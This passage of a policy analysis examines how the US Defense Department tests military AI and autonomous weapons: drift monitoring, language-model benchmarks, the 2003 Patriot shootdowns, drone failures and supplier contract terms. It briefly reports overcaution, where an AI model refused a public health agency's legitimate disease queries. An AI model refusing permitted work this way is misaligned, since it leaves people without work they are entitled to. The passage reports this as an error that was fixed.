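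GAO thinks the department could use such methods much more. In December 2025 it compared DoD's testing policies with the practices of leading companies, such as involving testers early, testing in repeated cycles and using digital twins (virtual copies of a particular product). The policies for the software and urgent pathways reflected some of these practices, but those for major programmes and the middle tier, which account for most spending on weapons, largely did not. GAO made 13 recommendations, and the department accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one. The audit covered weapons in general, so it provides little evidence about AI in particular, but the linear approach that GAO criticised suits AI even less well than it suits conventional hardware such as a new helicopter.

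### What happens after an update

The manual requires testing to continue while troops are using the system. The programme manager must write down the criteria that will trigger new tests. Testers must support monitoring of the fielded system, including automatic alerts, and ways to return it to an earlier version or a safer mode. They must also make it possible to detect "data drift" in time. Data drift occurs when the data a system encounters in use has come to differ from the data it was trained on.

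A drift detector for the drone could compare new images with the training set and raise an alert in the first week of snow. Unlike measuring accuracy in the field, this doesn't require knowing whether the drone's classifications were correct. That is useful because after a strike there may be nobody around to confirm what the wreck used to be. But the detector won't flag an enemy decoy that looks exactly like a tank in the training data.

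The manager who sets the trigger for new tests has a conflict of interest, because the same manager has to pay for them and accept the delay. A criterion such as "significant degradation" would satisfy the manual but might never trigger a test. A better criterion would name a figure, such as a drop in performance of two percentage points on any class of protected vehicle.

When a new version arrives, testers run regression tests, which repeat old test cases to see whether anything has become worse. Under the manual, these tests should be automated as far as possible, and with recorded images a computer could run many thousands overnight. Testers who look only at the overall score can miss a serious decline in one category. Suppose 1% of the test images show ambulances, and an update cuts the share of ambulances that the model recognises from 98% to 50%. The overall score falls by less than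 half a percentage point, and a small improvement on trucks would offset that drop. Testers should therefore compare the versions case by case and report the important categories separately.

Old test cases also become less useful as they are reused, because developers learn which ones the model keeps failing and fix those failures. The manual's solution is to add cases to the independent test set over time, including the tractors that caused trouble last winter.

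Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, doubts that central test organisations could keep up in a war. He said at a CNAS event that updates may come "in hours and days, not months and years", Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. He tentatively suggested training and certifying people in combat units to test AI themselves. These testers would know the local conditions best, but they would be short of sleep and testing a weapon that their own unit badly wanted to use.

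### Why language models are harder to test

Almost everything so far concerns software with a narrow job, such as telling tanks from tractors. General-purpose language models like Claude, which American forces used within Maven in the Iran war, can summarise reports, write code and propose plans. The Department of Defense manual contains the department's most detailed requirements for operational AI tests, but it excludes generative AI, the kind the department has been adopting fastest. It also excludes reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. DOT&E promised to update the manual once test procedures for these types of AI had matured, but the July 2026 listing shows no amendment. Other rules on software testing and security still apply.

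It can be hard to decide what counts as a failure. A classifier's answer is right or wrong, but a two-page summary of intelligence can be accurate in every sentence and still omit the one report that mattered, and two experienced analysts may disagree about whether it did. The reliability formula requires a clear count of failures, so testers can't use it on summaries until someone writes scoring rules that graders apply consistently.

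Trials are also harder to define. If testers put 100 questions to a model ten times each, they learn something about how much the answers vary, but they still have only 100 questions, not 1,000 independent trials. A slightly different wording may change the result, and so may the documents and tools connected to the model. For testing purposes, an office changes the system when it edits the model's standing instructions.

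Performance on one task is a poor guide to performance on another. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites HalluLens, a benchmark that measures how often models make up answers. Leading models did so on roughly 27% to 85% of short factual questions. The benchmark dates from 2025, so those percentages shouldn't be taken as a measure of current models, but the wide variation between models is probably more lasting. A department that knows only that a model is "state of the art" doesn't know where in such a range the model will fall on the department's own questions.

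Benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a common scoring method, are the usual way to compare models. They are cheap to run, repeatable and useful for identifying weak models. But small differences in score can be due to chance. On a 500-question benchmark, a 90% score has a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points either way, so a model that scores 91% may be no better. A more serious limit is that a public benchmark's questions may be in the training data. Commercial developers rarely disclose what they trained on, so a buyer often can't tell whether a model solved the questions or reproduced memorised answers.

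Private questions are the obvious remedy. In July 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US measurement agency, announced a platform that will grade models on exclusive data in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The questions stay private only if the tests run on computers the supplier can't access, and the questions still have to resemble the work soldiers do.

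The manual's remedy for narrow AI is to give testers the training data and the model's parameters, but this will be difficult with a commercial model whose developer regards both as its most valuable secrets. DARPA is looking for a testbed that would work only from a system's queries and outputs. It also notes that few tests account for how AI systems adapt to changing data. Testing from the outside is practical and treats all suppliers alike, but it can't rule out behaviour that appears only in situations the testers didn't think to create.

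Frequent new versions make each of these problems worse. Kane and Chaudhry write that eight companies may now supply models for the Pentagon's most highly classified networks, up from one before May 2026, and that the department has not expanded its evaluation staff and infrastructure to match. If each company released a model every three months, testers would have a new one to assess about every 11 days, and they would have to assess it for every task it is used for. Kane and Chaudhry argue that rushing these assessments is self-defeating, because operators learn to distrust a model when nobody has identified how it fails, and then work around it. That's plausible, but they also point out that a fluent answer with precise coordinates can persuade people to trust a model more than they should.

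The most workable approach is to test the model on one job at a time. Testers can't answer whether a model is reliable in general, but they can answer whether it copies the coordinates correctly from a particular type of report, and the 299-trial calculation applies again to that narrower question. However, approval then covers only that job, and users of a general-purpose chatbot will be tempted to give it others.

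### Attempts to build better tests

Wallin's *Safe and Effective*, published by CNAS in March 2025, examines weaknesses in how DoD tests AI and autonomous systems. Many of these weaknesses arise long before the test. Users or testers may not realise that a system contains AI, a problem Wallin calls "hidden AI", so he wants contracts to require suppliers to disclose which parts use it. He recommends identifying unusual systems by the characteristics that make them hard to test, rather than by a broad definition of AI that would also include well-understood older software. Developers should work with operators from the start, which is the lesson of the dogfighting program.

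Other recommendations are for the department to supply common, validated simulations, so that each programme doesn't build its own, and to define ethical principles such as "equitable" in terms testers can measure, with shared worked examples. Wallin also suggests loosening test-range safety rules for uncrewed systems, whose crashes endanger fewer people, to allow more trials. This idea deserves more attention than it usually gets, because statistically sound testing requires many trials.

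Wallin's proposals would make tests more relevant and cheaper to run. They wouldn't remove the limits on what a finite number of trials can show, and he accepted at the launch that there would always be "edge cases". His May 2025 follow-up (CNAS 2025) looked at one source of these, interactions between autonomous systems in the same environment. For example, two drones that each passed their own test may behave badly together.

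On 11 March 2026, a year after the first study, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence published a request for a common testing system, called MYSTIC DEPOT. They wanted benchmarks for government work and an "evaluation harness", meaning software that can run the same tests on any supplier's model and score the results in the same way. The harness had to run on unclassified, classified and disconnected networks, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an 'evaluation harness' to standardize testing* (2026).

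The Pentagon's request addresses several problems with language models. *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026) reports that suppliers had to explain how they would break complex abilities into smaller, measurable tasks and establish what a good score is. The benchmarks had to resist gaming. The test harness also had to simulate poor communications, run automated attacks and compare people alone, AI alone and mixed teams. Companies had 13 days to respond. No award was publicly known by early December, so it is unclear whether any company offered a product that does all this.

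The Federation of American Scientists memo proposes something similar as permanent policy. Suppliers would take part in benchmarking before the department awards a contract, while it can still decline to buy, and models would be retested regularly after fielding. The Chief Digital and AI Office would keep a central repository of benchmarks and results so that the Navy, for example, could see how a model had performed for the Army. The memo suggests funding this by adding $10 million to an existing $10 million budget for testing and research. It acknowledges that nobody has established how often a fielded model needs retesting.

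Testing before the award is the strongest part of the proposal. The repository is riskier. Shared benchmarks would spare the services a lot of duplicate work, but if the questions leaked, the tests would become worthless for every office that relied on them. Keeping part of each benchmark secret and regularly replacing that part would reduce the risk, but would use up much of the extra money.

The White House has also ordered standardised methods for testing and validating AI. NSPM-11 gave the Secretary of War, acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Director of National Intelligence until 3 October 2026 to submit them. Two White House officials then review the methods, which are to be published "where appropriate", so some or all of them may stay classified. A separate roadmap for computing resources, due on 3 September, should include an AI test range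 for national security uses, if Congress provides the money. Neither the methods nor the roadmap had become public by early December.

Kane and Chaudhry complain that the memorandum doesn't identify which office is responsible for assurance. That is true for the testing of individual models, but the memorandum does name the officials who must write the test methods. A standard method would at least let one agency interpret another's results. Agencies would still need people and test ranges to produce those results, and DOT&E has warned that deficiencies in test resources already compromise the department's ability to test and field effective weapons.

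The NSA has taken a key role in a voluntary government programme for testing commercial models. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in August, in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, that the agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. In October the NSA (2026) and other agencies published practices for preparing for and managing AI incidents, but these are not the test methods that the President ordered.

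## Has independent testing made fielded weapons more reliable?

Testing improves a weapon only if someone acts on the results, and by the early 1980s members of Congress doubted that anyone would. In June 1983 auditors told senators that the armed forces were fielding major weapons "with little or no knowledge of their actual performance capabilities", according to GAO's *Adequacy of DOD Operational Test and Evaluation* (1983). Testers were especially short of aerial targets and equipment to imitate enemy electronic warfare.

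Senator William Roth opened the hearing by explaining why insiders might not press for better tests. He said that contractors wanted to reach production as fast as possible, as did people in the Pentagon, whose reputations were at stake. He wanted somebody independent to check what a weapon could do, though he did not object to speed in itself. Acquisition Talk's *Why weapon systems are inadequately tested* (2019), which quotes Roth, mainly blames the services for giving programme managers reasons to skimp on testing.

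Congress created DOT&E that year to protect operational testing from the procurement bureaucracy, according to the watchdog group POGO's *Independent Weapons Testing Comes Under Fire, Again*. The Stimson Center's *Are We in a Pentagon Wars 2.0?* says the Pentagon's leaders objected vehemently. The first director, John Krings, did not take office until 1985.

By then the Army had already ordered production of the Sergeant York, an armoured vehicle with two 40 mm guns and a radar adapted from a fighter jet. It was meant to protect tank columns from Soviet aircraft and helicopters. The Army placed the order in 1982, before anyone had finished realistic trials. In 1985 testers put the gun through simulated battles and live firing. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled it that August, after the department had spent about $1.8 billion. He concluded that it improved too little on the Army's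 existing weapons to justify the remaining cost.

The cancellation was a success for independent testing, but an expensive one, since the Army had already bought about 50 vehicles. It is hard to say how much the tests contributed to the decision, because journalists and members of Congress had attacked the gun for years and Soviet helicopters were acquiring missiles that outranged it. The cancellation gave soldiers no better air defence, at least at first, but it spared them from relying on a gun that would probably have failed to protect them.

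### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot air-defence system had been in service for almost 20 years when it shot down two allied aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. The fullest public account of the first shootdown is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises a British board of inquiry.

On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait while a Patriot crew watched for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Patriot's software classified radar tracks by their flight profile and other characteristics, including any reply to an electronic "friend or foe" query. The Tornado did not reply, and its descent fitted the profile of an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. A symbol on the crew's screen indicated such a missile coming straight at them, and they had about one minute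 to decide whether to fire. They fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed, and killed both airmen.

A person decided to fire, but most of what the crew knew about the target came from the software. The board thought the classification criteria were much too broad, because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just the known threat from Iraq. The crew's training added to the problem. The US Army taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they had practised on generic threats rather than on identifying false alarms. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

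Several other causes were unrelated to the software's criteria. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery and had a poor picture of the airspace. The battery also lacked the codes for an identification mode that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

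The American investigation put more weight on the failed transponder. It found that the crew had followed existing procedures and found no negligence, according to the military news story *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

In early April a Patriot destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The Washington Post (2004) reported that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all taken the jet for an Iraqi missile. Extra reviewers may therefore help little if they all rely on the same mistaken radar track. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) describes a third incident, in which an American jet fired on a Patriot radar.

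The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a 2005 report. The panel described a largely automatic system whose operators had learned to trust the software. That approach suits a heavy missile attack better than airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. The panel also wrote that the identification equipment had performed poorly in many training exercises, and it was puzzled that nobody had pushed through a lasting fix. The Army therefore had evidence of at least this problem before the war.

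### Would today's checks have caught the fault?

Directive 3000.09 probably would not have required a senior review of the Patriot that fired at the Tornado. The crew chose to fire, and the directive exempts a supervised Patriot that defends a base against missiles, even in automatic mode. The directive would have required testing, and a statute would have required an operational test before full production.

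Those tests could have exposed the broad criteria. A tester who sent a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder down towards a battery might have seen the false missile symbol on the first pass, but tests that only sampled typical flights would almost certainly have missed it. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the campaign and Patriots shot down two of them, or roughly one in 20,000. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was no higher than that, testers would need about 60,000 sorties without an error. The rate among aircraft that flew towards a Patriot must have been higher, but it was probably still far too low to show up in a few dozen test flights.

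DOT&E's 2024 manual gives priority to unusual conditions, but someone still has to think of testing with a dead transponder. The missing radios and codes would be even harder to anticipate, since a battery normally arrives at a test range with all its equipment. A trial with some of that equipment missing would have been closer to the conditions that night in Kuwait.

Today's checks would probably have documented part of the fault. But production can go ahead even after a damning report, and the ignored results from the exercises give little reason to assume that anyone would have fixed it.

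### Drone boats and small drones

Most known failures of recent autonomous systems have happened in trials and demonstrations, before the systems were fielded. In July 2025, a drone boat stalled during a Navy test off California. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, a second drone boat hit its side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. Weeks earlier, a drone boat had suddenly accelerated while under tow and capsized the support boat, throwing the captain into the sea.

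That August, Reuters, which obtained videos of the collision, reported that a combination of software failures and human error caused both accidents. Communication had broken down between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. This resembles the interaction problem that Wallin warned about.

The Defense Innovation Unit then indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the companies supplying control software. Reuters did not report that L3Harris's software was at fault, and the company stood by its product. The Navy had already committed at least $160 million to BlackSea, which made one of the boats in each accident and was producing dozens of boats a month. If the trials had shown that the hull or engine needed a redesign, the Navy would have had many boats to modify.

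Anduril, a fast-growing American maker of drones and military software, has had the most public setbacks. In May 2025 more than a dozen drone boats running its Lattice software automatically went idle because they had not followed their instructions, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. That November, in an Air Force demonstration at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, an Altius drone was dropped from a plane and nosedived 8,000 feet into the ground. A second Altius spiralled down in a separate test. The Pentagon announced another purchase of Altius drones, worth up to $50 million, on the day of the demonstration, according to Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*.

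Officials had presumably prepared the purchase long before the test, although the timing looks bad. Two crashes are not enough to judge how reliable the drone is, and Reuters could not determine how many Altius test flights had failed.

Anduril sent about 40 of its Ghost reconnaissance drones to Ukraine early in the war. Four people told Reuters that the first model struggled against Russian electronic warfare and frustrated the soldiers who used it. One person with direct knowledge said the company had misunderstood how terrain and the jamming of satellite navigation could disrupt flight plans. Anduril delivered an updated model, Ghost X, in December 2023. In early 2025, a Ghost X spun out of control and crashed near soldiers during a US Army exercise in Germany. Anduril attributed the crash to a rotor problem that it has since fixed. An Army spokesman said the drone had performed strongly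 in cold, hot and high-altitude conditions, but that units wanted better power management in extreme cold.

Chomsky describes Anduril's published reply in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. The company runs thousands of tests a year and acknowledged that "we do fail … a lot". It accused journalists of picking out anomalies. By its account, several boats had to be towed back to shore because of a software fault, which engineers fixed before testing resumed. In one Altius trial, engineers spotted a dangerous recoil in the launch tube, corrected the software and flew successfully two days later. Anduril also said that 13 Army units had flown Ghost X for more than 1,200 hours in a year and praised its reliability.

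Anduril is right that its engineers would learn very little from a test programme with no failures. But flying hours are weak evidence of reliability without a count of failures. Anduril reports more than 2,000 hours for Altius but not the results, and its critics cite a handful of crashes without saying how many flights there were. A table of flights and failures by model and software version would do more to settle the argument than anything either side has published.

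Anduril also cited the view that an 85% solution today is "infinitely better" than a perfect one that comes too late. That depends on what happens in the other 15% of cases. A surveillance drone that crashes in a field costs money, but Patriot missiles killed three allied airmen in 2003, even though about 99.995% of coalition sorties passed without a Patriot shooting down a friendly aircraft.

### The Army's command network and Maven

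A different kind of check found security flaws in the Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a network that connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. Anduril had won a $100 million contract to build the prototype with partners including Palantir and Microsoft. On 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorising the prototype, wrote in a memo that the Army should treat it as "very high risk" because an enemy could probably gain lasting, undetected access.

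*Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (Reuters, 2025) reports that any authorised user could open all the system's applications and data, whatever their security clearance, and that the system kept no log of what they did. It also ran other companies' software that the Army had not assessed for security. One application had 25 high-severity vulnerabilities, and three others each had over 200 vulnerabilities still awaiting assessment.

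Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot and later said that it had corrected the problems within weeks. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, said that the service had worked with the developer to triage and mitigate the flaws (Collins, 2025, *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*). If these accounts are accurate, the security authorisation worked very well, because an official with the power to refuse found serious faults while the system was still a prototype. But the public evidence for the repairs comes from the Army and the supplier, which both have an interest in the programme's success.

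The same network did well in a live-fire exercise in Colorado. Anduril said that soldiers fired 26 missions with it and were much faster than a crew using the older equipment. An official who saw only the exercise would not have noticed the security problem, because a howitzer crew can fire quickly on a network that lets the wrong people read secret files.

The best-known accuracy figures for the Maven targeting software are out of date. Bloomberg reported in early 2024 that soldiers in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks about 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, and that Maven's figure fell below 30% in snow. These figures predate the war with Iran by two years and are weak evidence of how well the current software performs. They also don't count false alarms.

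Maven has expanded despite those figures. All the US combatant commands now use it, and the Pentagon is extending it to logistics, supply chains and budgeting, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). A 60% recognition rate could be acceptable in software that analysts use to decide where to look first, but it would be a poor basis for approving strikes at the pace of the campaign against Iran.

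### What DOT&E found in 2025

DOT&E's yearly count of verdicts is the closest thing to a systematic record. A system is "effective" if it can do its mission and "suitable" if troops can keep it working and use it safely. "Suitable" is closer to the ordinary meaning of reliable. The figures below come from DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) and cover only systems on which testers could reach a verdict.

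| Verdict | Fiscal years 2016–2024 | Fiscal year 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | 89 of 167 (53%) | 4 of 11 (36%) |
| Suitable | 77 of 159 (48%) | 3 of 13 (23%) |
| Survivable | 40 of 132 (30%) | 6 of 12 (50%) |

The drop in the first two rows may be partly luck. If each system had the same odds as in the previous nine years, four or fewer out of 11 would be effective about one year in five, and three or fewer out of 13 would be suitable about one year in 17. The nine-year figures are more informative. Over that period, fewer than half of the weapons were fully suitable when independent testers examined them, although their developers had had years to find the faults.

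In ten of its 28 system reports for 2025, DOT&E also could not judge at least one of these qualities because early tests had produced too little data. It rated the testing fully adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations. Reasons for the shortfalls included a lack of operational testing before early fielding and differences between the tested system and the one troops received.

DOT&E's overall figures combine AI systems with others, so they provide no success rate for AI. Its main findings on AI concern the department's ability to test AI systems. Testers need more expertise in software integration and data analytics to measure the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems. DOT&E wants a credible synthetic range for autonomous systems, and places where several uncrewed systems can operate together safely while instruments record the effects. It also plans to study what expertise the department lost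 in recent cuts to its testing workforce.

DOT&E still wants better aerial targets and more equipment to imitate enemy radars and jammers, shortages that the auditors also raised in 1983. Testers at an American range might therefore have struggled to reproduce the jamming that defeated the first Ghost drones in Ukraine.

The department also has more AI projects than one office can examine. DOT&E had 173 systems of all kinds on its oversight list in September 2025. GAO found that the department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. Many of those uses are probably harmless office tools, and one large weapon may include several uses, but DOT&E cannot be examining most of them individually.

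### Does testing cause the improvement?

The public cases are a biased sample in two ways. Journalists hear about spectacular crashes, which makes new systems look worse than they are. Accidents prevented because a tester found the fault go unreported, which hides much of the benefit of testing. POGO describes one less publicized case, in which DOT&E helped identify important deficiencies in the Navy's P-8A Poseidon patrol aircraft.

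DOT&E's success rates do not show whether testing made weapons more reliable. A low rate could mean that the weapons are bad or that the testers are strict, and in neither case does it show whether the weapons improved afterwards. There is also no comparable group of untested weapons. Programmes that escape independent testing tend to be cheaper, newer or simpler, so a difference in reliability might have nothing to do with the tests.

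Officials can also go ahead despite a poor result, and sometimes they have good reason to. FlightGlobal reported that DOT&E judged a new Navy radar jammer unsuitable for operations, mainly because of lingering reliability problems. Yet it performed at least as well as the old jammer against the threats in the tests, so a commander might sensibly prefer the new one when it works. The Navy's new missile for attacking enemy radars is more worrying. Only one of three tests in fiscal 2025 succeeded, and DOT&E does not expect the main operational test until after the Navy declares the missile ready for initial use. That test can still lead to repairs, but it will be too late to inform the decision to field the missile.

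The few systematic studies suggest that testing itself causes little delay. In 2015 GAO found few significant disputes between DOT&E and the services over operational testing, and those had limited effects on cost and schedule. A 2011 Pentagon review of several dozen late programmes found that faults exposed by tests had delayed far more of them than the tests had. DOT&E, which was not a neutral party, helped carry out that review. Both studies mostly concern conventional weapons, and neither measures how much more reliable the weapons became.

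If a test exposes a faulty engine, the delay comes right after the test, and a programme manager may blame the testers. Without the test, the engine would still fail, but later, when troops depend on it. GAO found in July 2026 that the department still struggles to deliver technology quickly and within budget. To fix this, it recommends requiring mature technologies.

Faults are also cheaper to fix when testers find them early. The Army spent $1.8 billion on the Sergeant York gun before stopping it, while developers of the Army's command network reportedly repaired a prototype in weeks. Software is easier to change than a gun, so the comparison exaggerates the benefit of early testing. Still, a late, formal test is poorly suited to AI, and the Defense Science Board (2024) called for continuous testing, including during training and operations.

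The department could get better evidence on whether independent tests work without spending much. It buys many small drones that do similar jobs, so it could put a randomly chosen half of the models through independent operational tests before issuing them, then count how often both groups fail in ordinary units. Commanders might object to giving troops drones that had not been independently tested, but cheap drones can already reach units without such tests.

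## What can a contract demand from an AI supplier?

No statute requires an operational test of most cheap drones or recognition software. Directive 3000.09 does require a service to test its weapons, but it can't make a company hand over training data or fix the faults testers find. Officials have to get those commitments into the contract, usually while under pressure to deliver the product quickly.

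### Eight terms for one product

If the Army bought the model that recognises armoured vehicles in drone video, it could ask for the terms below. The figures are examples, because no rule sets them.

| Term | What the supplier might promise | What the buyer cannot learn or correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| Performance threshold | At most one false alarm per 1,000 harmless objects, in snow as well as sun | Whether a poor result breaches the contract |
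| Access to the model and test data | The trained parameters, the training records and the results of every version tested | Whether the model had already seen the test pictures, and how many versions failed |
| Data rights | A licence to retrain the model or have another firm do it | A fault that the supplier will not fix, or will fix only at a very high price |
| Notice and approval of updates | A copy of each new version 30 days ahead, and the right to keep the old one | Whether the model in the field is the one that passed |
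| Incident reporting | A report within 72 hours of any serious error that any customer finds | Faults that other users have already discovered |
| Security duties | Controls on who can reach the parameters and training data | Whether somebody has stolen or tampered with the model |
| Warranty | Free repair of faults that appear within two years | Faults that appear after delivery, except at the buyer's expense |
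| Acceptance test | A government test on secret pictures before payment | A bad model, while the buyer can still refuse it |

A contract that sets a performance threshold also has to specify the test conditions, the number of trials and who will run them. A promise of 95% accuracy means little if the supplier can choose the test images. The contract also has to give the buyer a remedy if the product misses the threshold, such as a lower price or the right to reject it.

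A skimpy acceptance test can also leave the buyer without a legal remedy. Under the traditional federal inspection terms, the government's acceptance of a product is final except in cases of fraud, gross mistakes amounting to fraud, and latent defects, which are faults that a reasonable inspection would not have found. If the Army accepts the recogniser after summer trials and then discovers that it mistakes snow-covered tractors for tanks, the supplier can argue that the fault was not latent because anyone who tested it in snow would have noticed. An express warranty of winter performance avoids this argument if the warranty is still in force in winter.

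Data rights determine who may use, change and share what the supplier delivers. For software written for the military, the government normally gets broad rights if it paid for the development and narrow ones if the supplier did. Officials wrote those rules before large neural networks existed, and lawyers can dispute whether trained parameters count as software, technical data or neither, so a careful buyer names the parameters in the contract. Even then, a second firm hired to retrain an image-recognition model to work in snow would probably need the original images, labels and training settings, so a licence to retrain is of little use if the procurement office never received them.

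### Security duties and the 2026 NDAA

Defence contractors already have to report some incidents. A firm that holds sensitive but unclassified military information must protect its network and report a cyber incident within 72 hours of discovering it. But this rule covers break-ins, so it doesn't require a supplier to tell the Army when it learns from another customer that its model confuses ambulances with troop carriers.

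In section 1513 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, Congress required the department to write a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI it buys. The framework must cover risks such as disloyal employees, poisoned training data, tampering and theft. The standards extend to source code and trained parameters, and to firms that develop, deploy, store or host the AI. Another provision of the act requires the department to keep AI from the Chinese developer DeepSeek off its systems.

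Suppliers have no duty under section 1513 until the department amends its procurement regulations and contracting officers put the new clause into contracts. Congress asked for a progress report by mid-June 2026. Once the clause is in force, the recogniser's supplier would have to show that its training data was hard to corrupt, but not that the data covered snowy conditions.

### Inside the 2025 prototype agreements

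Outsiders rarely see what AI companies have agreed to. In July 2025 the Pentagon's central AI office, CDAO (2025), announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million each. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of paperwork for these awards, which the outlet obtained through a lawsuit.

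All four companies agreed to brief the department's officials on how their models perform and on likely future uses. In return, they could receive briefings on military missions, as well as benchmark datasets for the department's own uses. The datasets could help a company improve its product, but testers would then need different datasets to evaluate it.

The companies also promised "risk forecasting", meaning predictions of the dangers their next models might pose. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told the outlet that such forecasts have had little evidence behind them and tend to stress risks that suit the companies. She regards self-reporting as a conflict of interest and wants independent assessment instead. She is right that a forecast can't replace a test, but it may still be useful, since the developer sees a new model months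 before any outsider and can tell testers where to look first.

OpenAI signed an amended agreement on 27 February 2026 to put its models on classified networks. It provides for company engineers to work alongside military users, and it has a section headed "System Oversight", which the government blacked out completely. Because of such redactions, outsiders can't tell whether the agreements contain performance thresholds or a right to reject a model.

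According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), a contract document described models for national security work with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version but later withdrew the confirmation. OpenAI says it rejected the wording, and the Pentagon says no active contract with the company contains it.

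Refusals are hard to write into a contract because they can be either faults or safeguards. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Staff at a public health agency have good reasons to ask about dangerous diseases, so those refusals were errors, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix them. But a contract that only demands fewer refusals also rewards a supplier for removing the useful ones. A buyer could avoid this by listing the kinds of request the model must answer and the kinds it must decline, and testing both.

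### Commercial terms and dependence on one vendor

The military can get the terms in the table much more easily for a product it pays a firm to develop than for one already on sale. Federal law tells agencies to prefer commercial products when these meet their needs, and to buy them on terms close to those other customers get. For software, the government normally accepts the supplier's usual licence unless it conflicts with federal law or doesn't meet the agency's needs. Agencies have also long relied on the supplier's own quality checks before delivery, unless buyers in that market customarily do their own.

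These rules attract companies that would otherwise not seek military work. A developer with millions of civilian customers can refuse to disclose its training data to the Army and lose little revenue. If the department insisted on every term in the table, only developers of second-rate models might agree.

The standard commercial terms give the government some protection. The supplier warrants that the product is fit for the particular purpose described in the contract, although it generally doesn't have to pay for consequential damage, such as the loss of an aircraft. This warranty is weaker for a general-purpose model because the described purpose can be very broad. The 2025 prototypes, for example, were meant to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", and a court would have almost no way to judge whether a product was fit for that purpose.

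A buyer that depends on one vendor has even less room to bargain, because it can't credibly threaten to leave. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, admitted in September 2026 that it had been a mistake to rely on only one model for classified work. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that about 90% of that work had moved to other suppliers by then, six months after the order to remove Anthropic's products. The Maven targeting system had switched months earlier. Michael said that its users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than either. Those opinions don't show which model makes the fewest targeting mistakes.

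After falling out with Anthropic, the Pentagon signed agreements with seven AI companies to prevent "AI vendor lock", according to PYMNTS's *Pentagon Links With 7 AI Giants After Anthropic Dispute*. Competition should lower prices and make it easier to drop a supplier. It will do less to secure data rights and access to training records if all seven companies keep the same information secret. Switching also makes existing test evidence less useful, because testers have to examine a new model in Maven as a new product.

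### Who pays when an approved design fails

If a weapon injures someone because of a bad design, the manufacturer may escape liability. The leading case is *Boyle v. United Technologies*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1988. A Marine helicopter had crashed into the sea off Virginia, and the co-pilot survived the impact but drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch opened outwards and that water pressure had held it shut. By five votes to four, the justices held that a military supplier is not liable under state law for a design defect if it meets three conditions:

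- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment conformed to them.
- The supplier warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The reasoning was that the military must be free to trade safety against other qualities in its equipment, and that suppliers would pass the cost of lawsuits on to the government anyway. The protection covers claims by injured people, but the supplier is still bound by its warranty, and is still liable under the False Claims Act if it lied about the product.

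An AI supplier may struggle to meet the first condition, because a neural network's behaviour can't be set out in a drawing for an official to approve, as the design of a hatch can. A specification that says "recognise armoured vehicles" is not precise enough to cover cases such as tractors in snow. The supplier would have a better case if the government had approved detailed error rates and test conditions, so the rule gives suppliers a reason to want the performance thresholds that buyers should want too.

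A duty to warn encourages a supplier to disclose the failures it has found, but it covers only dangers that the supplier knew about. A firm that never tested its model in snow has no snow failures to disclose. A buyer can close that gap by requiring the tests in the contract.

People harmed in combat have an even harder time suing suppliers. After the USS *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, victims' relatives sued the United States and companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis air-defence system. A federal appeals court threw out the claims in 1992, largely because they arose from combat. Courts disagree about how far this protection extends to contractors, but families who sued over a faulty targeting model would probably face the same obstacle. Such lawsuits are unlikely to put much pressure on suppliers, so the government's contract terms matter more.

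### "Any lawful use"

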